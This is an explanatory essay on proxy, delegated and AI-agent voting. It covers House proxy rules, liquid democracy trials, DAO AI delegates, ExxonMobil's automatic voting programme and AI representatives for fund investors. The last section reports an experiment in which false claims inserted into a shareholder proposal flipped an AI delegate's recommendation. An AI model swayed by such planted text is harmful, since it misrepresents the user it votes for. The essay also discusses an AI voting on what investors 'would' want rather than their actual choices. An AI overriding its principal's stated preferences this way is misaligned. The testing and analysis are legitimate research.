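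Interpreters are acceptable because they pass on what the witness has said, much as a helper in Germany may communicate a decision that a disabled voter has already made. Expert witnesses have more freedom because the court wants their professional opinion. They may use tools to form that opinion, but they still have to defend it. In September 2026, one expert's use of ChatGPT for his report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit backfired at trial, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

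### The citizenship oath

Immigrants who become US citizens finish the process by taking an oath. They promise to support the Constitution, give up their allegiance to other countries and, when the law requires it, bear arms or do other service. They also declare that they take on the obligation freely.

The oath gives the government almost no new information. Before taking it, the applicant has filled in a long form and attended an interview, so an official could predict with near certainty that they will take it. The government still requires the oath because the applicant becomes bound by saying the words, and a prediction that they would say them doesn't bind them.

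US law lets the government waive the naturalization oath for people who cannot understand it because of a disability, so they can become citizens without taking it. A guardian may handle their application but does not swear allegiance in their name. Waiving the oath seems more honest than pretending that they took it through someone else. The same solution wouldn't work for voting, because waiving the voter's choice would leave the ballot blank.

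### Hired soldiers in the Civil War

Military service was once a personal duty that people could pay others to perform. Under the Union's draft law of 1863, a man called up for the Civil War could provide a substitute or pay the government $300, close to a year's wages for a labourer. Grover Cleveland, who later became president, paid a Polish immigrant $150 to serve for him. The army mainly needed able-bodied men, and a substitute could meet that need as well as the man he replaced.

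Draft substitution ended because it was unfair and worked badly. Opponents complained of "a rich man's war and a poor man's fight". Their anger contributed to the New York draft riots of July 1863, in which more than a hundred people died and white mobs murdered Black residents. Brokers supplied unfit men, and some substitutes took the money and deserted. The Confederacy, which was running out of soldiers, abolished substitution at the end of 1863. In 1864 the Union stopped letting most men pay $300 to avoid service, but it accepted substitutes until the end of the war. Congress banned them in the draft law of 1917.

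This history is a weaker argument against AI agents than it first appears, because an agent that did someone's jury service would not force a poorer person to do it, and a subscription costs far less than a year's wages. Desertion is more relevant, since a substitute's interests differed from those of the man who paid him, and an AI company's interests may differ from its user's. A shared duty also gives people a personal stake, which even a perfect substitute would remove. Voters who may have to fight have a reason to think carefully about supporting a war, and people who may have to serve on a jury have a reason to care how trials work.

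### Proxy voting in the US House

During the pandemic, the US House of Representatives let absent members vote by proxy under *H. Res. 965* (2020), which gave the proxy no choice in how to vote. An absent member named a colleague as proxy in a signed letter. Before each vote, the colleague had to obtain an "exact instruction" from the absent member, announce it to the chamber and follow it. Nobody could act for more than ten members. An absent member could cancel the arrangement at any time, and voting in person cancelled it automatically. A summary by the House Rules Committee Democrats stressed that "this is not a general proxy" and said the instructions had to be in writing.

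A standing instruction to vote with the party leadership would therefore not have been enough. A prediction would not have been enough either, although members of Congress usually vote with their party and are probably easier to predict than almost any other voters. The House was also better able to enforce its rule than an election office would be, because its votes are public and an absent member could immediately check that the colleague had followed the instruction. An AI agent could have done the colleague's job quite easily if the rules had allowed it.

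The legal dispute continued despite the precise instructions. House Republicans sued in 2020, but the courts dismissed the case because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts. Texas then challenged the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which the House had passed in December 2022 as part of a spending package of about $1.7 trillion. Of the 427 members who recorded a vote on the package, 226 did so by proxy, so only 201 were in the chamber. The House then had 431 members, and a majority would have been 216.

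The Constitution sets the House's quorum, the minimum attendance for doing business, at a majority of members. In *State of Texas v. Department of Justice et al* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for Texas, explaining that this requirement stops a minority of members from passing laws for the whole country. A three-judge appeals panel disagreed in 2025. One of the judges, James Graves, wrote that the proxy rule "did not violate anyone's fundamental rights" and served majority rule, according to The Washington Times (2026).

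The full Fifth Circuit reheard *State of Texas v. Blanche* (2026) and ruled for Texas by nine votes to eight on 20 November 2026. The majority held that members must be physically present to count towards a quorum. Henderson (2026), in *Court Rules House Proxy Voting Unconstitutional in 9 to 8 Vote*, reports that Graves dissented, arguing that for over 200 years the House and the Senate have let measures through without counting who was present, so long as no member objected. This is a serious objection because it suggests that Congress has often treated attendance as a formality. The ruling only stops the federal government from enforcing the pregnancy law against Texas as an employer, and the Supreme Court may yet review it.

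The majority objected that the members were absent. Even perfect instructions to a proxy could not cure that, so nobody needed to show that a proxy had misreported a member's vote. The reasoning concerns the quorum, so it would not obviously invalidate proxy votes if enough other members were in the room. It also applies poorly to ordinary voters, who don't have to meet and, in most elections, have no quorum to form. Members of Congress also already act for other people, whereas a citizen who appoints a proxy passes on only their own vote.

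The House no longer allows proxy voting. When a bipartisan group pressed in 2025 for new parents to be able to vote remotely, Republican leaders agreed to "vote-pairing" instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fifth Circuit grills DOJ on legality of House’s pandemic-era proxy voting policy*. A member who is present and would have voted the other way agrees not to vote, so the parent's absence doesn't change the margin. Nobody votes in the parent's name, but the parent has to find an opponent willing to sit out the vote.

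## Trials of liquid democracy

In liquid democracy, members delegate the decision itself and the delegate can pass it on to someone else, whereas proxies in the House could only repeat an exact instruction. This makes liquid democracy the nearest precedent for giving an AI agent general permission to vote. Political parties, a technology company and blockchain organisations have tried it, with mostly disappointing results.

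### How delegation works

Every member of a liquid democracy has one vote on each question and can either cast it or delegate it to another member. Deseriis (2022), in *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?*, lists four defining features: members can always vote directly, they can take back a delegation at once, they can choose different delegates for different subjects, and delegates can pass on the votes they receive. Hardt and Lopes (2015), in *Google Votes*, propose a "golden rule" for delegation: "If I give you my vote, I can see what you do with it."

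Suppose a small party has five members and must decide whether to support the bus tax. Anna has delegated transport questions to Ben. Ben knows little about buses and has delegated questions about them to Carla. Carla votes yes for herself, Ben and Anna. David and Emma vote no, so yes wins by 3 to 2.

Anna may never have met Carla, but she can see how Carla voted on her behalf. If she disagrees, she can vote no herself before voting closes. Carla then has two votes, and the no side wins 3 to 2. If Ben had voted no instead, he would have taken Anna's vote with him, because her vote reaches Carla through him, and the no side would have won 4 to 1. Anna's vote on housing is unaffected, because she has delegated it to Emma. If Carla delegated her transport vote to Anna, the delegations would form a loop that the software would have to detect and break.

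Anna's delegation is a standing instruction that says who decides but not how to vote. It would fail the Dutch rule for proxies, which requires the voter to name a candidate. It also differs from the permission a user would give an AI proxy, because Carla votes as she thinks best and nobody expects her to guess what Anna would have wanted.

### LiquidFeedback in Germany's Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party tried liquid democracy because its membership grew so fast around the 2009 federal election that its conferences, which were open to every member, might become unmanageable. Many members didn't want to replace them with an assembly of delegates. On 13 August 2010 the party launched a national voting platform that ran on LiquidFeedback software. Swierczek, one of the software's four designers, reports in *5 years of Liquid Democracy in Germany* (2011) that more than 3,000 members registered,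 and that about two months after the launch the party conference adopted 28 proposals members had prepared on the platform.

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence on how members used the platform. It analyses records up to November 2013, which cover 13,836 registered users, 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, and 14,964 delegations. Most voters held no delegations, but 38 held more than 100. Delegations became more concentrated over time.

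These "super-voters" alarmed many members, though they changed fewer results than one might expect. When Kling and colleagues subtracted all the delegated votes, 84.9% of results stayed the same. Delegates with enough votes to decide a result reversed it only about a third of the time. However, this comparison treats everyone who delegated as absent, and some of them would otherwise have voted, perhaps differently from their delegate. Kling and colleagues also warn that delegates who have held back so far may not always do so. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) points out that super-voters' good behaviour is no argument against spreading power more evenly.

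Delegates were poor predictors of how the members they represented would vote, so a member who delegated often got a vote they would not have cast. Before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegates on only 61% of the proposals on which both had voted, while two random members agreed on 51%. Members may have chosen delegates for being competent or active rather than like-minded.

Delegated votes also skewed towards approval. As members gained experience of voting directly, they became more critical, and their approval of proposals fell from about 80% to below 50%. With delegated votes included, approval settled at about 70%, just above the two-thirds that proposals typically needed. Kling and colleagues suspect that social pressure discouraged delegates from voting no, since a no from someone with 100 votes would sink a proposal and everyone would know who was responsible.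 They see the effect as stabilising, but a member who had grown sceptical before delegating might see it as a bias.

Several things weakened the platform. Its results never bound the party. The Berlin branch thought it would be illegal to bind party bodies to them, and the national party treated them as an opinion survey. Deseriis, who interviewed developers, delegates and elected politicians, found that the software had caused a crisis of trust between its supporters and opponents. The party's board also blocked a plan to use the software as a permanent online conference. A debate about super-voters followed a party congress in 2011, and many users stopped taking part.

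The members also disagreed about secrecy. The designers had intended people to vote under their own names, so that anyone could check the count. Many Pirates wanted pseudonyms, and the party allowed them, which meant members could no longer verify the count. Eisel (2012) reported in *LiquidFeedback verfehlt Demokratietest* that the designers publicly dissociated themselves from the party's use of their software in September 2012. AI agents' voting records pose the same choice between secrecy and a count that anyone can check.

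The party lost much of its support in 2013. The Swedish party Direktdemokraterna, in its *History*, attributes this largely to weak internal democracy, since the platform was only advisory, and to power struggles and scandals.

### Google Votes and Demoex

Google's trial was calmer, partly because most of the votes were about food. A few engineers built Google Votes on the company's internal social network, and about 15,000 employees used it to cast more than 87,000 votes between March 2012 and February 2015. Over 62,000 of those votes came from a 2013 fair where staff chose snacks for the office kitchens. One vegan employee advertised his expertise on a mailing list, and 14 people delegated their votes to him.

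The system told people whenever a delegate voted for them, so they could overrule the vote or end the delegation. It also warned delegates before sending these notices and let them cast only their own vote if they preferred. These are good safeguards, but the trial barely tested them. Delegated votes made up just 3.6% of the total, or roughly 3,100 votes in the three years Google ran the experiment. Hardt and Lopes call this significant for a group to whom delegated voting was new. It could equally mean that people see little reason to delegate when the question is easy and they can vote with a click. The designers were still planning new features in 2015 and give no reason for the experiment's end.

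Demoex, short for "democracy experiment", was a party that tried the idea in an elected council. A teacher and a group of school students founded it in Vallentuna, a suburb of Stockholm with about 30,000 residents, and in 2002 it won a seat on the town's 41-member council. Its only programme was a promise that its councillor would vote as the members decided online. Nollen's *Demoex* (2010) describes how members debated the council's agenda on the party's website and voted by the day before each meeting. The councillor then followed the result.

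Voters re-elected Demoex in 2006 and 2010, so its promise evidently appealed to some of them, but the party abandoned delegation. Demoex later merged with two similar parties to form Direktdemokraterna, which says Demoex abandoned delegation partly because the company that supplied its voting software went bankrupt in 2004, but mainly because members felt that delegation in a small group concentrated power unhealthily. Demoex lost its council seat in 2014.

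The part of Demoex that lasted longest was the closest to carrying out an instruction, with the councillor voting as the members had decided. The bankruptcy is also a small warning for anyone who would rely on an AI company to vote for them, since the company can fail between elections.

### Experiments with too much delegation

The Pirates and Demoex worried about concentration largely because they saw it as unfair. Concentration can also make decisions worse. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022), by Mooers, Campbell, the economist Alessandra Casella and colleagues, reports two experiments that tested this.

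In the first experiment, 300 people voted in groups on which of two boxes held a prize. Each person received a private hint and knew how reliable it was. Experts' hints were right 70% of the time, and everyone else's were right between 50% and 70% of the time. In some rounds non-experts could delegate to an expert, and in others they could abstain. Everyone won if the group chose correctly, so nobody had a reason to vote for the box they thought was wrong.

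Delegation can help in this game, because people with nearly worthless hints can pass their votes to someone better informed. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, some level of delegation always beats a vote by everyone. But the possible gain is small, and it requires restraint. These are the best results that theory allows:

| Group | Everyone votes | Best use of delegation | Best use of abstention |
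|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 expert | 71.7% correct | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| 15 people, 3 experts | 83.2% correct | 84.3% | 84.9% |

To reach these figures, only about 22% of non-experts should delegate in the small groups and 16% in the large ones. People delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but abstained at about the right rate.

The differences between the groups' results under the three rules were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times with new groups drawn from the participants, and compared only the decisions on which the rules disagreed. Majority voting did better than delegation in 70% of the simulations for groups of five and in 67% for groups of fifteen. It did better than abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively.

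People might have delegated so much because the researchers gave them exact percentages to compare. In the second experiment, which left these out, 550 people watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether the few that moved together were going left or right. The experts were the fifth of participants who had recently done best. People still delegated far more often than they abstained, and majority voting did better than delegation in 87% to 97% of the simulations, depending on group size. On the easier version of the task, the experts were right 63% of the time and the others 58%, but participants believed the experts were right 71% of the time. Users could easily overrate a fluent AI agent in the same way.

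Mooers and colleagues conjecture, plausibly, that people compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others are delegating too. In the first experiment's groups of five, people whose hints were at least 65% reliable still delegated 37% of the time, but they abstained only 9% of the time in the abstention rounds.

Both experiments had a correct answer that everyone wanted. Many political questions have no such answer, and a voter may delegate to somebody who shares their values rather than somebody better informed. The results therefore apply best to the factual side of a decision, such as whether a bus tax would shorten journeys.

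### Nine voters and one delegate

Delegating to a better-informed person can make a group less likely to decide correctly, as a short calculation shows. Suppose nine people vote on a question with a right answer, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. A correct majority needs at least five. The probabilities for five, six, seven, eight and nine are 25.1%, 25.1%, 16.1%, 6.0% and 1.0%, so the majority is right 73.3% of the time.

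Now suppose all nine delegate to an outsider who is right 70% of the time. Each has chosen someone more accurate than themselves, but the group is right only 70% of the time, because nobody is left to outvote the delegate when they are wrong.

The table shows what happens in between, if the outsider has no vote of their own.

| Voters who delegate | Group is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% |
| 1 | 75.7% |
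| 2 | 75.9% |
| 3 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 71.6% |
| 5 to 9 | 70.0% |

One or two delegations help the group. A fourth delegation leaves it worse off than if everyone had voted directly. With five, the delegate holds a majority, so the remaining voters cannot change the result.

The accuracy lost when everyone delegates to the same person grows with the size of the group. Ninety-nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one person who is right 70% of the time, the group is still right only 70% of the time.

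### Many agents, one model

If a million users have AI proxies that run on the same model, those proxies may behave much like one delegate with a million votes, even though each serves only one user.

Suppose nine people want the better of two bus routes, and each lets an agent vote for them. Each agent picks the better route 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the agents share a model and always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many agents there are.

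Real agents would fall somewhere between these cases, because each would have different information about its user. Agents that knew their users' views well would reproduce the differences between people, so votes would not become concentrated. But agents on the same model that know little about their users will tend to answer alike, as the opinions on Habermolt suggested. Agents are likely to have little information about their users' views on new ballot questions, which are also where busy users most want help.

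Human voters don't make independent mistakes either, because they read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. The 73.3% figure is therefore too high for the nine voters. The concern remains, though, because a common model would add a new source of shared error. Using several companies' models would help only if the models made different mistakes, and in the vaccine-safety comparison all three were less accurate for the same party.

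A shared model is also harder to notice than a super-voter. The Pirates could count the members who held more than 100 delegations and argue about it. A user with an AI proxy would see only the vote cast by their own agent. That would satisfy Google's golden rule but wouldn't reveal whether the same model had chosen half the votes in the election. An organisation could publish how many votes each model cast if it could reliably identify the models, including when different products are built on the same one.

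The restraints on human delegates would also be weaker for AI agents. Kling and colleagues attribute the super-voters' moderation to members choosing delegates carefully, votes being public and the risk of losing delegations overnight. Few people choose an AI agent for its political judgement, since they mostly use it for email and shopping. A dissatisfied user who withdrew permission would change only one vote, while an update to the model could change thousands. Critics raise a similar concern about the few firms that advise shareholders how to vote.

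### AI delegates in blockchain organisations

Some organisations already let people delegate votes to an AI. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) makes decisions through publicly recorded votes, often on a blockchain, and software can carry out the result. Members usually get votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own, rather than one vote each. Mooers and colleagues note that several DAOs control billions of dollars and use liquid democracy. Many members take no part, and turnout is often well below 10%.

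The company Blockful offers AI delegates to members of ENS DAO, which runs a naming service for blockchain addresses. According to Blockful's *AI Delegate Manifesto*, each delegate has a stated bias, and a member can choose one or write instructions for a new one. Stating the bias is more honest than claiming neutrality, and the arrangement is closer to choosing a party than to having a personal proxy. The manifesto describes plans and gives no figures on how the delegates voted or how many people used them.

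*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) simulated one AI voter, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The AI voter could read the proposal, the members' discussion, similar past decisions and the running tally. It chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, while the average human voter had backed the winning option 76.6% of the time. Without the discussion or the running tally, the AI voter matched the result 91.7% of the time.

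The AI voter's agreement with the results is weak evidence of its ability because most of the proposals were hardly in dispute. On the median proposal, the winning option received 99% of the voting power, and a program that approved everything might have done nearly as well. Agreement with the result is also an odd test of a delegate, since a member who votes with the losing side has not made a mistake. The AI voter did not try to predict any particular member's preference, so the study provides little evidence of how well it would represent one.

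On the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power, the AI voter matched the result only 54.2% of the time, so it disagreed with about 71 outcomes. On average, it sided with 67% of the individual voters but only 45% of the voting power. This put it closer to ordinary members than to the large token holders, which some members might welcome. But if enough inactive members had delegated to it, it alone could have reversed the decisions it disagreed with.

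## Shareholder votes cast by standing instruction or by AI

Shareholders, like members of most DAOs, vote in proportion to what they own. Company law gives them much more freedom to delegate their votes than election law gives citizens, so automatic voting has gone further in companies. ExxonMobil already votes the shares of more than 100,000 investors by standing instruction, and some researchers want AI to predict how the customers of investment funds would vote.

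### Why shareholders can vote by proxy

A share usually carries one vote, so investors can gain influence by buying more shares, and nobody expects them to have equal power. ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the fund company Vanguard as holding 10.4% of the company. The complaint that a Dutch proxy gains extra votes would make little sense at such a meeting. Owners may also hire others to manage their property, and voting is part of managing shares. In most US states a power of attorney can cover a person's shares but generally not their ballot.

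Companies also need proxies to reach a quorum. ExxonMobil can do business at its annual meeting only if the owners of most of its shares attend or send a proxy, and few would attend. The proxy can have a good deal of discretion. If an investor signs ExxonMobil's proxy form but leaves the choices blank, the company votes as its board recommends. If participants in the company's savings plan give no instructions for their shares, the plan's trustee votes them as it thinks best.

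Secrecy matters less in shareholder votes than in public elections, where proof of how someone voted helps vote buyers. ExxonMobil normally keeps individual votes confidential, except to meet legal requirements or in special circumstances, but it receives a copy of any proxy card on which a shareholder has written comments. Its automatic voting programme sends participants a record of how it voted their shares, which is mainly useful to them for catching mistakes.

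### ExxonMobil's retail voting programme

US law limits how long a proxy can last. Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* quotes the two relevant rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Rule 14a-4(d)(2) forbids a proxy for "any annual meeting other than the next annual meeting", and rule 14a-4(d)(3) forbids one that covers more than one meeting. Shareholders who want the same person to vote for them every year must therefore renew the appointment each time.

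ExxonMobil wanted to let individual (retail) investors give it one standing instruction to vote their shares with the board at every future meeting. Without special permission, this would have conflicted with both rules. On 15 September 2025 the SEC's staff sent the company a no-action letter, saying they would not recommend enforcement if it went ahead. Such a letter doesn't change the rules or bind a court. According to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025), the staff relied on several features of the programme, including that investors must opt in, get a yearly reminder, and can override the instruction at any meeting or leave the programme.

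Other companies may copy ExxonMobil's programme. SEC staff told the law firm Skadden that a company that copies it closely does not need its own no-action letter, though the staff would like to talk to the company first (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, *SEC Grants No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*).

Participants choose whether their instruction covers every question or leaves out contested director elections and any merger, acquisition or sale of a business that needs shareholders' approval. Once a year ExxonMobil reminds participants that they are enrolled, tells them how it voted their shares and explains how to leave. Participants whose instruction covers every question get an extra reminder before a meeting with a contested election or a merger.

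The company votes the shares on or about the day it files its proxy statement, the document that sets out the questions and the board's recommendations. In 2026 it did so on 8 April, seven weeks before the meeting on 27 May. Participants still receive voting papers, and if they vote on a question themselves, their vote replaces the automatic one and they stay enrolled. Leaving the programme on or after 8 April affected only later meetings, so participants who wanted to change their automatic votes for the May meeting still had to vote themselves.

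The programme could still grow considerably. Retail investors own almost 40% of ExxonMobil's shares, but they voted only 25% of those shares at the last annual meeting before the programme began, according to BCLP's *SEC staff authorizes use of standing voting instructions by retail shareholders* (2025). That left roughly 1.2 billion retail shares unvoted. By 1 March 2026, investors had enrolled 119 million shares in the wider version and 31 million in the narrower one, or about 3.6% of the whole company. Even if all 150 million had previously gone unvoted, they would make up only about an eighth of the unvoted retail shares.

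### The May 2026 meeting

The most important vote at ExxonMobil's annual meeting in May 2026 was on whether to move its legal home from New Jersey to Texas, where it already had its headquarters. ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Voting Results* (2026) lists 71.2% in favour. A proposal from New York City's police pension fund, which asked the company to add voting options independent of the board, got 23.5%.

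Even a carefully drafted standing instruction can leave people unsure what it covers. ExxonMobil's change of legal home to Texas was legally a merger, so the programme did not vote the 31 million shares enrolled in its narrower version, and their owners had to vote themselves. Some of them may not have thought of the move as a merger, and ExxonMobil explained the point in its proxy statement.

The programme probably voted close to 119 million shares for the move, allowing for some late enrolments and overrides. That was far too few to decide the result. More than 3.6 billion shares were present or represented at the meeting, although brokers may not have voted all of them on this question. If between 2.5 and 3.6 billion shares voted on it, removing 119 million yes votes would have lowered support only to about 70%. Removing all 150 million automatic votes against New York's proposal would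 have raised its support to 25% at most.

The programme could decide a close vote. If 3 billion shares were voted, 119 million of them automatically, a board proposal would pass with the support of only 48% of the other votes. If the owners of half the previously unvoted retail shares enrolled, adding about 600 million automatic votes to 2.9 billion others, the board could win with about 40% of the other votes.

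### The dispute over the programme

ExxonMobil's main argument is that the programme gives retail investors a convenience that others already have. It points out that several large institutions let their clients choose to vote with the board automatically, and that the activist group As You Sow runs a service that automatically votes investors' shares in line with the group's own agenda. Retail investors had told the company that they found voting cumbersome. The company also says that 90% of retail investors' votes over five years supported the board. The Texas Stock Exchange's *TXSE Welcomes Exxon Shareholder Vote to Redomicile to Texas* (2026) called the May result "a decisive win for retail investors", though the move would have passed easily without the programme.

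New York City's Comptroller's Office, which submitted the pension fund's proposal, supports the aim of getting more retail investors to vote but objects that the programme offers them only the board's side. It also accuses ExxonMobil of inconsistency, because in 2019 the company urged the SEC to prohibit funds from automatically following the recommendations of proxy advisers, the firms that tell large investors how to vote. ExxonMobil replies that it was objecting to institutions that hand over votes on other people's shares, whereas participants in its programme are deciding how to vote their own. That distinction is fair, but the board still has a conflict of interest.

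Directors make recommendations on their own election and on executives' pay. They also recommended the move to Texas, whose governor has said its law is designed to make suing board members harder, according to Wilson (2026), in *ExxonMobil's Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*. Wilson argues that the programme favours the very people whom the votes are supposed to hold to account. (Wilson's firm sells voting research to institutions, so it has an interest in the dispute too.)

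The Comptroller's Office suggested adding an option to vote against management, or policies that investors could customise. ExxonMobil says its directors would breach their duties if they asked shareholders to vote against what the directors believe is best for the company, and that anyone else is free to start a rival programme. It seems reasonable that a board shouldn't have to solicit votes against its own recommendations. But a rival would have to find and persuade investors whom ExxonMobil can already reach through their banks and brokers. An independent operator that offered several policies, including the board's, would address both objections.

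Both sides also make claims about what retail investors want. To counter ExxonMobil's 90% figure, the Comptroller's Office cites data from Broadridge, which processes shareholder votes, showing that retail investors supported environmental and social proposals more than institutions did in 2025. Both claims can be true, since retail investors could back the board on most questions and still support such proposals more often than institutions do.

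Two opponents of the programme, As You Sow and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, asked the SEC in September 2025 to withdraw the letter. The City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System, a Florida pension fund, sued on 14 October. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2025) accuses Exxon Mobil's directors of violating federal law and breaching their duties to shareholders. The complaint calls the programme a "blatant power grab" that exploits "retail shareholder apathy", according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program* (2025). A second Florida fund sued in December, seeking an injunction and damages, according to *Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters' Retirement System v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, published by its lawyers, BFA.

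A federal judge in New Jersey later transferred a police pension fund's proposed class action to Texas because its connection with New Jersey was too weak, according to Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*. The decision did not settle whether the programme is legal.

### An instruction, not a prediction

Under its programme, ExxonMobil votes participants' shares by a rule they know before they join, without guessing what they think. Once the board has published its recommendations, participants can work out exactly how the company will vote their shares. Two people who chose the same version always have their shares voted the same way, whatever their opinions.

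ExxonMobil could instead have used its 90% figure to predict that owners who didn't vote would probably have agreed with the board, and voted all their retail shares that way. If people who don't vote have similar views to those who do, it would have been right more often than most of the AI agents that researchers have tested. It would also have voted more than a billion shares without their owners' authorisation. Nobody proposed this, and the SEC staff's letter depended on people opting in.

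Still, participants know the rule but not the questions they will be voting on. ExxonMobil's board approved the move to Texas on 10 March 2026, so someone who enrolled in October 2025 could not have had it in mind. The instruction lets the board choose the answer, much as Anna's delegation left transport questions to Ben. It would fail both the Dutch test for proxies and the one the House used. The right to override helps only participants who read the voting papers, and many participants presumably joined to avoid reading them.

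### AI representatives for fund investors

People who own shares through an investment fund usually have even less say, because the fund's manager votes on their behalf. Some large managers now let investors pick from a short list of voting policies, such as one based on environmental goals or religious values. Few investors use this option, and only 2% of those eligible took part in a Vanguard pilot, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025). Another proposal is an "investor assembly", in which about 150 randomly chosen investors would discuss the trade-offs and write guidelines for the manager. One of its proposers, the political theorist Hélène Landemore, also co-wrote that paper.

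Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative. An investor who generally supports climate proposals might make an exception for the industry they work in. A ready-made policy would miss that exception, but an AI that had asked about the investor's reasons might catch it.

The fund would calculate support for a proposal in three steps.

1. Each investor *i* gets a weight, *vᵢ*, equal to their share of the money in the fund. If *sᵢ* is the amount they invested, *vᵢ* = *sᵢ* / Σ*sⱼ*, where the sum covers everyone in the fund.
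2. From what it knows about the investor, *xᵢ*, and the text of the proposal, *pₖ*, the model estimates the probability that the investor would vote yes, P(*yᵢₖ* = 1 | *xᵢ*, *pₖ*).
3. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's weight and adds up the results. Predicted support is Σ*vᵢ*P(*yᵢₖ* = 1 | *xᵢ*, *pₖ*).

The fund could then split its shares between yes and no in that proportion, or cast them all with the majority. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to first round each probability to a yes or a no. A made-up fund with three investors shows how much this choice can matter.

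| Investor | Amount invested | Weight | Probability of yes | Weighted, unrounded | Weighted, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | $60,000 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greg | $30,000 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Hana | $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Total | $100,000 | 1.0 | | 0.48 | 0.70 |

A fund that votes with the majority would vote no if it used the unrounded figures and yes if it rounded them. Rounding gives Farah's entire weight to yes, although the guess that Farah would vote yes is barely better than a coin flip. If the probabilities are accurate, the unrounded total is the better estimate of the group's support. But the fund would then be estimating opinion without asking anyone, and nobody would really have cast a vote on Farah's behalf.

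Voting on predicted preferences is easier to defend for a fund than for an election office. The fund manager already votes the shares, usually without knowing what investors think, so a prediction would replace the manager's judgement without taking a vote away from Farah. Even a rough prediction might be an improvement. The Brazilian study also suggested that models are better suited to estimating a group's views than to casting one person's vote.

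As safeguards, Fulay and colleagues propose that the fund ask investors about their views when they join and periodically afterward, using both open and multiple-choice questions. It would tell them how their representative voted and why, and let them correct it. Before relying on a model, researchers would ask investors to vote on real proposals and compare their answers with its predictions. The closest trial so far, the Stanford class with its 62% match, suggests that it would be hard to predict individuals' votes well enough to pass this test.

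The paper acknowledges further risks. Models may predict some groups' views less accurately than others', and similar representatives may all make the same mistake. It is unclear who would be legally responsible for a vote that misrepresented an investor. Investors might also lose interest, although most have so little now that Fulay and colleagues think explanations from an AI could increase it.

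### Predicting a better-informed vote

Fulay and colleagues want the AI to eventually predict how an investor would vote with much more time and knowledge. They connect this to "extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Suppose Greg opposes a report on factory safety because he assumes it would cost millions. If the report would cost very little, the AI might vote yes on his behalf.

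Predicting how Greg would vote if he were better informed is appealing because few people want their votes to depend on a factual mistake. Researchers can check a prediction of his actual vote by asking him, but to check this one they would first have to inform him, and the result could depend on which facts and arguments they chose. They could do this with a sample of investors, much as an investor assembly would, but not with everyone on every proposal.

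Correcting the AI also becomes harder. If Greg complains that he would have voted no, that no longer shows the AI was wrong, because it was not meant to match the vote he would have cast. It has stopped acting as his delegate and become more like a trustee, deciding what is best given Greg's values. Fulay and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn against imposing a single "correct" preference and suggest that the AI show users its reasoning so that they can accept or reject it. Greg would then hear an argument and make up his own mind, so the AI would be acting much more like an adviser.

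### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

Fund managers also use outside help to decide their own votes. Two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, control over 90% of the market, and research suggests that an ISS recommendation may move a vote's result by 20 percentage points, according to *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a Free Systems article by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall. Hall also discusses reports that JPMorgan is replacing these advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ for votes on $7 trillion of clients' assets. JPMorgan had disclosed very little about the system's design when he wrote.

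JPMorgan presents Proxy IQ as a way to apply chosen principles without an outside adviser's agenda, and does not claim that it predicts what each client wants. As Hall describes it, Proxy IQ is not an AI proxy for individual investors. Hall points out that somebody still has to choose the principles and put them into words.

Hall built an imitation of ISS by giving Claude Sonnet 4 instructions that summarized ISS's principles, then compared its answers with ISS's positions on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time. But small changes in the instructions, such as stressing long-term value for shareholders instead of accountability to everyone the company affects, noticeably changed the agreement rate. Hall seems to have adjusted the instructions using the same 35 proposals, so the system might agree with ISS less often on new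 ones.

### Swaying an AI delegate through the text it reads

Hall also built a personal delegate with a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5. He worked with it on a description of his views on corporate governance. He then chose a hard case to test it, a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall would have given. One correct yes-or-no answer is little evidence of accuracy, though the matching reasons make a lucky guess less likely.

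Hall then altered the proposal's text to sway the delegate, adding false claims about who supported it. The delegate now recommended voting yes, even though neither the proposal's request to Microsoft nor Hall's views had changed. Hall says it took about ten minutes to find a way to change the delegate's answer.

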